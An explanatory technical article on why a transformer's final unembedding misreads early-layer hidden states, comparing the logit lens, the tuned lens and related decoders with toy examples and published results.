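# Why a transformer's final decoder misreads its early layers: changes of representation across depth

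## How a layer's state is turned into words, and three ways that can go wrong

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. These models take in text and predict what comes next. The text passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises a long list of numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The list has the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply the matrix earlier, for example after layer 10 of 48, and see which words score highest.

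In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and reported in *interpreting GPT* that the results mostly made sense. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and good guesses appeared well before the final layer. The method, which nostalgebraist named the logit lens, did much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on one passage it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design. Researchers disagree about why. A garbled reading of an early layer could mean that the decoder is wrong for that layer or that the layer has nothing to decode yet, and the output looks equally bad in both cases.

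### From tokens to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up a vector for each input token in a table called the embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 coordinates.

The attention part of each layer then brings in information from earlier token positions, and the MLP part, a small ordinary neural network, works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that all layers use but that does no processing of its own. The hidden state after a layer is the value of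 that sum at one token position, so a ten-token sentence has ten hidden states at each depth.

A layer works on a normalised copy of the raw sum, whose size can vary a great deal. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Root-mean-square normalisation, common in newer models, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the square root of the average squared coordinate. The original transformer normalised after each addition, which changed the stream itself. Most language models now use pre-layer normalisation. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) describes this as moving the step inside the residual branch, where it affects only the layer's input, and adding one extra normalisation just before the prediction.

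The model makes its prediction with a single matrix, the unembedding W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. To compute a token's score, or logit, the model multiplies the token's row by the normalised final state, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so in a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 give 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 102 and 100.

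To judge an early reading, researchers mostly use two numbers. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token: a perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing evenly among 20 tokens. KL divergence compares one distribution with another. For a reference distribution p and an approximation q it is, in bits,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

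where v runs over the vocabulary. It equals zero when the two agree, and it grows as q underrates tokens that p favours. It is not a distance, though. Swapping p and q changes the value, and two small divergences in a row can add up to less than the divergence between the endpoints. This tripped up nostalgebraist, whose plots for GPT-2 seemed to show the state leaping away from the input in the first layer and then gliding towards the output. A commenter objected that KL values cannot support a picture of movement along a path. When nostalgebraist measured divergence from the input as well, the leap was still there but much smaller.

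### Setting the later layers to zero

Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $u_k$ for the update that layer k adds. In a model with L layers and pre-layer normalisation, the final state is

$$h_L = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + u_{\ell+2} + \dots + u_L,$$

and the logits are $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$. The equation is exact for every $\ell$, because the stream is a plain sum. Belrose and colleagues get the logit lens from it in one step: they set all the updates after layer $\ell$ to zero. What remains is

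$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer $\ell$, "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream" (*What do your logits know?*, 2026).

In GPT-2 the guesses keep changing until late in the stack, so the later layers do add something. The working assumption is only that if $h_\ell$ leans towards some answer, it does so along the same directions that the unembedding reads at the end. Later updates then sharpen or revise the answer, but they aren't needed to make it readable. The derivation doesn't guarantee this assumption, which may hold or fail in a given model at a given depth, and Belrose and colleagues call the choice of zero "somewhat arbitrary".

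The derivation also depends on the architecture. If normalisation comes after each addition, every later layer shifts and rescales the whole sum, so $h_\ell$ does not reach the end intact, and one final normalisation cannot reproduce those steps. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which examines a chess-playing network, describes an extension of the lens for models of this kind. Hyper-connections, a newer departure from the plain sum, split the residual stream into several parallel streams and learn how to mix them from layer to layer, according to *mHC-SSM* (2026), which tries a constrained version in a small language model. An early state is then multiplied by learned mixing weights on its way to the end, so deleting the later updates no longer leaves the simple formula. Ordinary residual connections remain the norm, and the arguments about the logit lens concern models that have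 them.

### One space, many possible directions

In a model with a plain residual stream, early and late layers share the same coordinate system. The early state $h_\ell$ is one of the terms in the sum that makes up $h_L$, so coordinate 12 after layer 3 and coordinate 12 after layer 30 are the same slot, and a number that an early layer writes there stays until some later layer adds its negative. When a reader of *interpreting GPT* wondered why the dimensions should line up across layers, the reply was that the model has residual connections. A popular explanation of the lens's failures, that early layers use a different coordinate system from the last one, is therefore not literally true of such a model.

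Which direction carries which feature can change with depth. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "the animal is a cat", and its feature direction is the direction in the residual stream along which the model represents it. Layer 5 might write "cat" along one direction, and layer 20 might cancel that and write "cat" along another. Belrose and colleagues call such changes representational drift. Real models show signs of it. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models and found that concept directions turned substantially as the concepts took shape, although the measured amount of turning depends partly on how finely the method divides the layers.

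Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. This requires first folding the normalisation's learned weights into the neighbouring matrices, because those weights act on single coordinates. The unembedding would rotate too, so the logit lens would produce the same words as before. The lens can misread an early layer only when directions change between that layer and the last one. As an extreme case, nostalgebraist imagined a model that makes the same predictions as GPT-2 but in which every layer first applies an arbitrary rotation to its input. No information would be lost, but multiplying an early state by the unembedding would give nonsense.

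### Rotation, offset and scale

A toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a residual stream with two coordinates can illustrate the possible faults. The unembedding's row for cat is (1, 0) and its row for dog is (0, 1), so the cat logit is the first coordinate of the state and the dog logit is the second. We can ignore normalisation for now, because dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

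Suppose that the early layers represent cat as (0, 1) and dog as (−1, 0), which is the final arrangement rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. The unembedding gives the cat state a logit of 0 for cat and 1 for dog, so the decoder outputs dog. It also outputs dog for the dog state, where the logits are −1 for cat and 0 for dog. The early states still distinguish the two words, and rotating them 90 degrees clockwise before decoding, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x), makes both outputs correct. In a model with residual connections, the later layers must produce the same rotation by adding (1, −1) to the cat state and (1, 1) to the dog state, and the logit lens leaves out these updates.

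To see the effect of an offset, suppose the directions agree from the start, with cat as (2, 0) and dog as (0, 2), but the early layers add a constant (0, 3) to every state and the later layers always remove it. The cat state becomes (2, 3), so dog wins by 3 to 2. The dog state becomes (0, 5), which is still read as dog. The offset biases the decoder towards the same word whatever the input, and subtracting (0, 3) corrects this. Training does not strongly discourage such a constant, because the loss depends on the final state, where the constant is gone. Belrose and colleagues raise this concern about real models. If the later updates are far from zero on average, the network may have learned to rely on their average as a fixed correction, and the logit lens then gives the unembedding a kind of input that it never gets in normal use.

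A successful repair does not show which fault the state had. Rotating the two offset states by 30 degrees clockwise, instead of subtracting anything, turns (2, 3) into about (3.2, 1.6) and (0, 5) into about (2.5, 4.3). Both states then decode to the right words, even though the feature directions never moved in this model. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates to adjust, so there are many more ways to fit a correction that works but doesn't match the fault.

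Scale causes errors only when the state is normalised before decoding. An example needs a third coordinate, which the unembedding ignores. The cat state (2, 0, 0) has a root mean square of √(4/3), about 1.15. Dividing by that gives a logit of 1.73 for cat and 0 for dog, or an 85% probability of cat. Changing the third coordinate to 100 raises the root mean square to √(10,004/3), about 57.7, so the logit gap between cat and dog shrinks to 0.03 and the probability of cat falls to 51%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.37 bits.

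Cat still leads dog, but by so little that a small shift can reverse the order. For example, layer normalisation adds a learned constant after the division. If that constant raises dog's score by 0.1 relative to cat's, dog overtakes cat when the gap is 0.03 but not when it is 1.73. Deleting the third coordinate before normalising restores the original reading. The error arises when the large value is present in the early state but has shrunk or disappeared by the last layer, because training fits the unembedding only to the proportions of final states. Real models do have a few coordinates with unusually large variance, which researchers call rogue dimensions.

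### When the answer is not there yet

In all of these examples, the early state differed between cat and dog, so a better decoder could recover the difference. In other cases, the state doesn't contain the needed information. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". Right after the embedding, the state at the last position encodes only the token "is" and, in some models, its place in the sentence, so it is the same vector for both prompts. Because a decoder is a function of the state, no decoder can return Paris for one prompt and Tokyo for the other. The information about the country is at another token position until attention moves it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a newer decoder called the Jacobian lens, makes the general point that the stream at each position initially holds almost nothing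 beyond the identity of the token there.

A decoder can produce sensible-looking words even from such a state. Elhage and colleagues worked out that a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding, predicts best by learning how often each token follows each other token, so that "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. A decoder fitted to the earliest states of a full-sized model can learn the same statistics. Plausible words from layer 1 are therefore poor evidence that the state holds anything about the question in the prompt.

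The middle layers are harder to classify. After some layers of attention, the state at "is" may well contain "France" and "capital" but not yet "Paris". A decoder with enough capacity, and with some geography in its training data, could then derive "Paris" from them. The strict claim that no decoder can recover the answer therefore holds only while "France" and "capital" are missing too.

The residual stream can also hold a lot of content that has little to do with the next word. A component at right angles to every row of the unembedding adds nothing to any logit. Few directions in a real model meet this condition exactly, since there are usually many more tokens than coordinates. But Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the embedding and unembedding mostly interact with a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest available for layers to pass information to one another.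 A state could therefore contain many useful intermediate results and still decode to nonsense.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether models rotate old content into an answer or write a new one. Oskin trained 12-layer models of GPT-2's smallest size, took hidden states from before and after the layers where the prediction appears, and fitted the single rotation that best maps the earlier states onto the later ones. The rotation captured 38% of the change. By Oskin's measure, 64% of the later state was new content, at right angles to the rotated earlier state. The states also grew to 1.74 times their former length, which a rotation cannot do. As a check, Oskin inserted a deliberate rotation between two layers, and the measure classed it as 100% rotation. When Oskin decoded every layer, the model's eventual prediction ranked first and stayed there from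 layer 9.2 onwards, on average. For 39% of positions, this happened only at the last layer.

This evidence suggests that late layers mostly add the answer in these models, so a fixed rotation of the earlier states would not have uncovered it. The models are very small by current standards, with 125 million parameters, and a single rotation fitted to all states would miss a model that moves different features in different ways. Whatever the model's size, though, Oskin observes that a hidden state is the same vector whether the model reached it by rotating old content or adding new content, so no decoder of that state alone can show which happened. Distinguishing the two requires comparing layers or intervening on the model.

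These possibilities have led to four views of the early layers. The logit lens assumes that residual connections keep all layers close to one shared coordinate system, so the unembedding can read an early state directly wherever there is a prediction to read. Belrose and colleagues hold that each layer needs its own translation, and their tuned lens puts a fitted matrix and offset before the unembedding so that the decoded output matches the model's final output. The Jacobian lens is based on the view that the translation should follow cause and effect, so it translates an early state using the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final state. The fourth view is that early layers hold something other than a prediction, which calls for decoders that do not aim at the model's own next word. One such decoder is Patchscopes, which Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*,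 describe as inserting the hidden state into a separate prompt and having a language model continue the text.

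## The view that all layers share one coordinate system

Support for reading every layer with the unembedding came first from nostalgebraist's experiment on GPT-2, and then from arguments about how transformers are built.

### GPT-2 decoded at every depth

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and decoded every second layer. The plots gave the top-scoring token at each depth, the rank of the token that the model eventually chose, and the KL divergence between the early distribution and the final one.

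Many early guesses were wrong but of the right kind. After "aut", the start of "autoregressive" in the passage, an early reading completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers corrected it. After "175", where the passage continues with "billion", the earlier layers gave "million" and the final layer gave a comma. The lens therefore follows the model's own prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. By the middle layers, the model's final choice usually ranked near the top, even when another token ranked higher.

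Some predictions appeared much later. In one test, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurred twice, and the model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time. The token ranked low until the very last layers, even though the model only had to copy it. In a text that repeated itself many times, the repetition showed up only in the upper half of the network.

Decoding the first few layers almost never returned the input token, even where the output was nonsense such as "Garland". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoding the raw embedding mostly returns the input token. After one layer, that token usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. That is still well above chance, and the first "plasma" kept an unusually good rank, so some trace of the input remains in the readout. The model must also keep enough information about "plasma" to copy it later, whether or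 not the unembedding can decode it.

To explain why the lens works, nostalgebraist pointed to residual connections and weight decay. With a residual connection, a layer can leave the state unchanged by learning to output zero, so layers tend to keep an existing arrangement unless there is a reason to change it. Weight decay is a training penalty that grows with the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the model needs a total change of size 1, and a change of a given size needs a weight of the same size. The penalty is 1 if one layer makes the whole change, but only 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, if ten layers each make a tenth of it. The penalty therefore favours many small changes. In the comments under the post, nostalgebraist added that this continuity across depth makes the late layers represent something close to the final output.

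Small changes between layers can still add up to a large one. A model could turn its feature directions by 90 degrees over 48 layers at less than 2 degrees per layer, and the unembedding would then misread the earliest states completely. Weight decay gives a reason for neighbouring layers to be alike, but the lens works only if distant layers are alike too. The residual connection gives a stronger reason to expect this, because it preserves a direction by default, and turning it gradually would take an update at every layer.

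The explanation also fits poorly near the input, as nostalgebraist acknowledged. If representations changed gradually, early layers should look like the input and late layers like the output, with a slow shift in between. One commenter replied that a large change at the first layer is natural, since the embedding is a guess based on one word and the first layer adds hundreds of words of context. But GPT-2's raw embedding decodes to the current word rather than a guess at the next one, so the added context can't fully explain the change.

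### Written once, read by many layers

The structural argument doesn't depend on GPT-2. If we set normalisation aside and multiply the sum of updates by the unembedding, we get

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_\ell + W_U u_{\ell+1} + \dots + W_U u_L.$$

The first term on the right is the logit lens reading before normalisation, which is a running subtotal of the final logits. If the state after layer 10 gives "cat" a lead of 3 over "dog", that 3 is part of the final sum, and later layers have to add to it or outweigh it. The final normalisation then rescales the total. A garbled reading is also a real subtotal, because the layers so far have raised the scores of irrelevant tokens and later updates will have to cancel or outweigh them. This is a strong point in favour of the fixed decoder, because a decoder with a fitted correction generally doesn't return a subtotal of the model's own scores.

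A similar calculation applies between layers. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix with which one layer writes by the matrix with which a later layer reads, and call the product a virtual weight because it acts like a direct connection between the two. If layer 3 writes "cat" and layers 5, 12 and 20 all use it, all three must read the direction that layer 3 wrote. Keeping that direction fixed saves work, because if layer 10 moved "cat" to a new direction, it would have to detect the old one, cancel it and write the replacement, and layers 12 and 20 would need different reading matrices from layer 5.

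*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also argues that a common format lets a model write an intermediate result once and use it in many later computations. Its Jacobian lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer, and these directions connect more broadly to the weights of other layers than other directions do. *Talking Heads* found a narrower version of this format in two language models, where earlier layers wrote features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them from there.

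All of this shows that layers which share information must agree on a direction, but not that it must be the unembedding's direction. Elhage and colleagues note that every layer reads and writes through its own linear maps, which training can set to anything. So earlier layers could agree among themselves on a direction that the unembedding doesn't read. The Jacobian lens directions seem to behave somewhat like this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their average cosine similarity to the unembedding's directions (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction) is near zero in the early layers and climbs to about 0.7 between roughly layers 38 and 58. The model may well have a common format, but for much of its depth that format isn't the one the logit lens assumes.

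There are also limits to how long information persists in the stream. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components clear space in it. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they detect a direction and write its negative. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per coordinate could already have written to the stream. Erasing old content would be useful in such a crowded stream because it would free that content's direction for new information.

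*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a case where the final decoder seems to miss a middle step. Given "best of times", the model went on to produce "worst". The unembedding could read the parts of the model that turn "best" into "worst" only at layers 9 to 11. With a fitted map for each layer, those parts became readable from layer 3, and one unit at layer 5 decoded to "opposite". A fitted map can contribute information of its own, so this doesn't prove that the model works with "opposite" at layer 5. But if that reading is right, the model represents the abstract step along directions that differ from the unembedding's.

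### A running guess that each layer improves

Iterative inference, the strongest version of the shared-coordinates view, holds that the state at every depth encodes a full guess at the next token and that each layer improves that guess slightly. nostalgebraist likened this to the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. If this is right and the guess stays in the output's coordinates, the lens should give a sensible distribution at every layer, the distributions should move steadily closer to the final one, and harder questions should take more layers to settle.

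Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, provide a good test of these predictions. They wrote short family stories that end just before a relationship word. In one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must predict that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". The stories needed between 2 and 10 steps of reasoning, and the models ranged from 120 million to 14 billion parameters. In every model, the lens gave family words a very high combined probability from about two-thirds of the way through. In several of the larger models, the probabilities of these words and of the correct answer began to rise a few layers earlier for stories that needed fewer steps, as iterative inference predicts.

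The final layers fit less well, because they don't simply improve the guess. In almost all the models, the probability of family words dropped again near the end, and the distribution became more spread out. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, got up to 50% of the ten-step stories right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank to be filled in. Curth and colleagues think this may come partly from the format, since the model was trained for chat prompts and the test used bare stories. They suggest that the general pattern arises because the last layers adjust the model's confidence.

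The early layers are a problem for iterative inference too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested Google's 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". Through layer 15 the lens never ranked the correct token first, and accuracy then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Scoring only the top-ranked token exaggerates how sudden the rise is, because a token could climb from rank 200,000 to rank 2 without changing the score. Even so, the lens gave no correct answers at more than half of the layers.

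Billa also reports that accuracy peaks just before the last layer for most types of prompt, which would match the late decline in the family stories. This result is doubtful because the lens at the last layer should reproduce the model's output exactly. Billa's best lens accuracy on geography prompts is 28%, but the model scores 60%, so the two figures must come from different procedures or different prompts.

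Shared coordinates hold up best in looped transformers, which pass the state through the same small stack of layers many times. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained such models to follow chains of relations from one entity to the next. In one design, the lens decoded the correct intermediate entity after every pass with 100% accuracy at the position where the model gives its answer, even on inputs of 15 tokens, when training inputs had at most 12. When Liang and colleagues swapped in the state from another example, the model usually applied its next relation to that example's entity, so it was using the information the lens had decoded.

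However, a looped model is under strong pressure to keep its directions fixed, because the same weights process the state on every pass. In this design, training also scored inputs of different lengths after different numbers of passes, so the output matrix learned to decode states from many depths. An ordinary transformer's unembedding is trained only on final states. The looped result shows that a network can keep a running answer in output coordinates when training rewards it, but ordinary training rewards this only indirectly.

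### Choosing the uncorrected lens on purpose

Several researchers in 2026 knew about fitted corrections but chose not to use them. Curth and colleagues wanted to measure how close each state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, whereas a correction fitted to the final output would estimate what the state will become. Liang and colleagues likewise used the model's own output matrix to test whether an intermediate state was already aligned with it. For this purpose, a garbled reading is a result because it shows that the state is still far from the form that the model can output.

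*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) examines counting, which language models often get wrong even when a probe, a simple decoder trained on their hidden states, recovers the count. The probe's directions were almost at right angles to the rows of the output matrix, with an average cosine of 0.035, compared with 0.115 for a probe of the token the model was about to produce. Retraining nine rows of the output matrix raised the probability of the correct digit from 0.9% to 44%. A trained decoder would have correctly shown that the model had the count, but only the fixed decoder shows why the model got the answer wrong.

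Billa also uses the fixed decoder to predict how well steering vectors will work. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the hidden state to change the output, and it works at some layers and for some concepts but not others. Billa built 24 small sets of two-answer prompts and found that the best lens accuracy on a set predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Adding a vector to the state changes the logits by roughly the vector's own lens reading, so a direction that the unembedding can't decode has little direct effect. Because the unembedding matrix is fixed, it also can't learn the task itself, as a trained probe might. The correlation depends on well-matched prompts, though. Across Billa's original five prompt types, which differed in format and number of answers, it was 0.18 and not significant.

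Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected a similar link but found many exceptions. Nadaf steered each model by adding the average difference between its states for prompts with worked examples of a task and its states for prompts without them. Across 12 tasks and 6 models, steering worked in 10 task-model combinations where the lens couldn't find the answer at any layer. The lens found the answer but steering failed in only 3. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, more than 20 layers before answers became readable.

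Comparing the vectors helps reconcile the two results. Billa's vectors separate prompts with one answer from prompts with other answers, so they point towards a particular word. Nadaf's carry something more like an instruction, such as "give the opposite", which later layers can act on without the unembedding decoding it. Nadaf also applied the lens to prompts without examples, where the model may not have been working out the answer. Still, the exceptions show that a direction can strongly affect the output even when the lens decodes nothing meaningful from it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, is suitably cautious in using the raw lens only on the last ten layers and treating the readings as evidence of what is decodable, not of what causes the output.

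The choice of lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open model can be used to explain the behaviour of a closed one, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign that this significantly affected the results. The check was exploratory, with a single training run per lens.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the Jacobian lens as a refinement of the logit lens, but calls the logit lens "in practice" a "very useful tool" that captures much of the same content in the layers where it works. On one Sonnet 4.5 prompt that required working out "Mars" and then "red", both lenses showed the two words in the upper layers. Below layer 58, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah", while the Jacobian lens still gave "color". Reports disagree about which lens is better.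 *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* favours the Jacobian lens for practical work because it takes little compute to fit, whereas *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2.

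## The view that each layer needs its own fitted translation

Most of the early evidence for the fixed decoder came from GPT-2, which turned out to be easier to decode than several later models. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* announcing a notebook that tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open family of models from the research group EleutherAI. The lens did badly on GPT-Neo and later on other model families. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues responded by fitting a separate correction for every layer.

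### Models that the logit lens could not decode

Commenters on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* report that, in the notebook, the lens worked fairly well on GPT-2 at every size, but on GPT-Neo it returned extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. It did a little better on the larger GPT-Neo models, where its output made partial sense at some layers.

One commenter found that the token vectors in the smallest GPT-Neo's embedding matrix have an average length of 11.4, while the mean of all the vectors has a length of 11, so nearly all of each vector is a constant that every token shares. The average cosine similarity between two tokens was 0.93, and it fell to 0.0024 once the commenter subtracted the mean. As a result, GPT-Neo's raw embeddings, unlike GPT-2's, all decode to the same top token, the one with the longest vector. So GPT-Neo has, at least at its input, a very large offset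 of the kind described earlier with cat and dog.

The notebook's repair was to keep the last transformer layer as part of the decoder:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $F_L(h_\ell)$ is the update that the last layer computes when given $h_\ell$ as input. If GPT-Neo's last layer does most of the conversion into output form, this formula applies that conversion to $h_\ell$. But the last layer was trained on states from the layer just before it, so it can misread a much earlier state, just as the unembedding can. Belrose and colleagues call this fix only partially successful. They included the last layer when they decoded GPT-Neo-2.7B, and the results still made no sense before layer 21.

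The lens failed in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the input token. This may be an accurate reading, since the residual stream starts out containing the input token, but it isn't a guess at the next word. The lens therefore extracts different kinds of information from different models, and sometimes from different layers of one model, which makes its readings hard to compare.

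### Measuring the bias of a readout

Even where the lens gives sensible words, it may favour some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues average the lens's probability for each token over all positions in a large dataset. They do the same with the model's final probabilities and take the KL divergence between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{bias}_\ell = D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell),$$

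where $\bar p(v)$ is the model's average probability for token v and $\bar q_\ell(v)$ is the lens's average at layer $\ell$.

Because the measure averages first, it ignores ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 90% on half of the texts and 10% on the other half, with the remaining probability on "dog". An early readout that gives "cat" 60% and 40% is much less confident, but it also averages 50%, so its bias is zero. A readout that gives 30% and 10% averages 20%, so its bias is 0.32 bits. It still gives "cat" a higher probability on the first half of the texts than on the second, but its average probability for "cat" is too low.

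For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last transformer layer included. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens about a sixteenth of the overall probability that the model gives them, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each token. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M, another EleutherAI model, differ by only 0.0068 bits from those of Pythia 12B, which has 75 times as many parameters.

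The Pythia comparison also shows that low bias is weak evidence of a good readout. The 160-million-parameter model predicts text much worse than the 12-billion-parameter one, yet their average token frequencies are almost the same. A decoder that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average frequencies would have no bias. Low bias is therefore a minimum requirement for a readout, and the logit lens on GPT-Neo was far from meeting it.

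Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased readout cannot be a belief that the model updates from layer to layer. A rational agent's belief shouldn't move in a predictable direction. If the agent expects to raise its probability for rain from 20% to 50% tomorrow, it should already be at 50% today. An agent that breaks this rule will accept bets that lose it money on average. In the example with the biased readout, someone could buy tickets that pay 1 if the next word is "cat", at the price that the early layer implies. The tickets would cost 0.2 on average and, if the final probabilities are right on average, pay out 0.5.

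The bet depends on that last condition, because a readout could differ from the final output by being closer to the truth. This is very unlikely with a gap of 4 to 5 bits, since training pushes the model's average frequencies towards those of real text. A more serious limit is that the argument applies only if the readout is supposed to be a belief. Curth and colleagues used the raw lens to measure how close a state is to output form, and for that purpose a bias of 5 bits is a finding about the state. The argument also doesn't show whether the fault lies in the decoder or in the state.

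### Building the tuned lens

The logit lens replaces all the later updates with zero. The tuned lens replaces them with something better, in two steps. First, Belrose and colleagues add a learned constant vector to the state before decoding:

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

If the later layers always subtract (0, 3), as in the earlier cat-and-dog example, training can set $b_\ell$ to (0, −3). In this way, $b_\ell$ accounts for everything the later layers add regardless of the input.

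A constant can't correct directions that change, and it can't shrink a coordinate whose variance is too large. Belrose and colleagues found both problems in real models: a few coordinates had very high variance at some layers but not others, and the overall pattern of variation among hidden states drifted with depth. So they also multiply the state by a learned matrix with d rows and d columns, where d is the number of coordinates:

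$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix and offset make up the layer's translator. A matrix can rotate the state, stretch it, mix coordinates or delete some of them, so it can repair every fault in the cat-and-dog examples.

It helps to rewrite the translated state as

$$A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell = h_\ell + \big[(A_\ell - I)\,h_\ell + b_\ell\big],$$

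where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The true final state is $h_\ell$ plus the sum of the later updates, so the bracket stands where that sum would be. Whatever else a translator is, then, it also serves as a linear approximation of the layers it skips, at least as far as they affect the output. The formula fits equally well with a change of format and with an imitation of later computation.

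Training adjusts each translator to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. The target is the model's own prediction, mistakes included. If the target were the actual next word, a translator could reduce its loss by learning facts about language that the model never learned.

Each translator starts as the identity matrix with a zero offset, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million tokens in total. Where possible, the text comes from data that the model's developers held out for validation. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors, while the logit lens needs no training.

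An alternative would be to train a new unembedding for each layer, as researchers had done with image classifiers. Because the vocabulary is large, this would take many more parameters than training translators. In the largest GPT-2, a translator matrix has 1,600 × 1,600, or about 2.6 million, entries, while an unembedding has 50,257 × 1,600, or about 80 million. New unembeddings for all 48 layers would have about 3.9 billion entries, more than twice the number of parameters in the model. Belrose and colleagues also found that new unembeddings needed more training steps and larger batches, and often ended up with worse perplexity. The tuned lens keeps the original unembedding, so each of its outputs is one that the model would produce from some final state, and the lens can't introduce new relations between tokens.

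### How well the fitted readings predict

Belrose and colleagues tested the translators on about 16 million tokens of held-out text. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model with the same architecture and training data, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. Its results also varied less between separately trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it removed most of the bias, and it gave sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens gave none.

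Belrose and colleagues used BLOOM 560M to test whether the translators merely do what the last transformer layer would have done. They decoded the model with and without that layer, and the tuned lens had much lower perplexity either way. The translators must therefore correct something that the last layer does not.

The tuned lens is expected to beat the logit lens, because it starts as the logit lens and is then trained to match the model's final output. The size of the gain is more informative, since a single matrix and offset per layer might have closed much less of the gap. But comparing the logit lens with the full tuned lens doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the matrix and how much from the offset.

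The approach also assumes that each layer works on a prediction of some kind. Belrose and colleagues tested this in Pythia 6.9B by comparing each layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the state would worsen the final prediction. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly away from that direction. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in size, but random vectors with that many coordinates rarely reach even 0.0006. So the layers tend to improve the final prediction. Because the gradient takes all the later layers into account, a layer can do this even if the unembedding can't decode its state directly.

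The readings were also useful for tasks the translators weren't trained on. A model should settle on the answer to an easy question in an early layer, and it should also have learned to answer it early in training. Belrose and colleagues compared the depth at which answers settled with the time of learning in Pythia 12B, using 143 versions of the model saved during training. The two correlated positively on all 11 tasks with the tuned lens, but negatively on two of them with the logit lens. For a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. However, the logit lens did better on three tasks.

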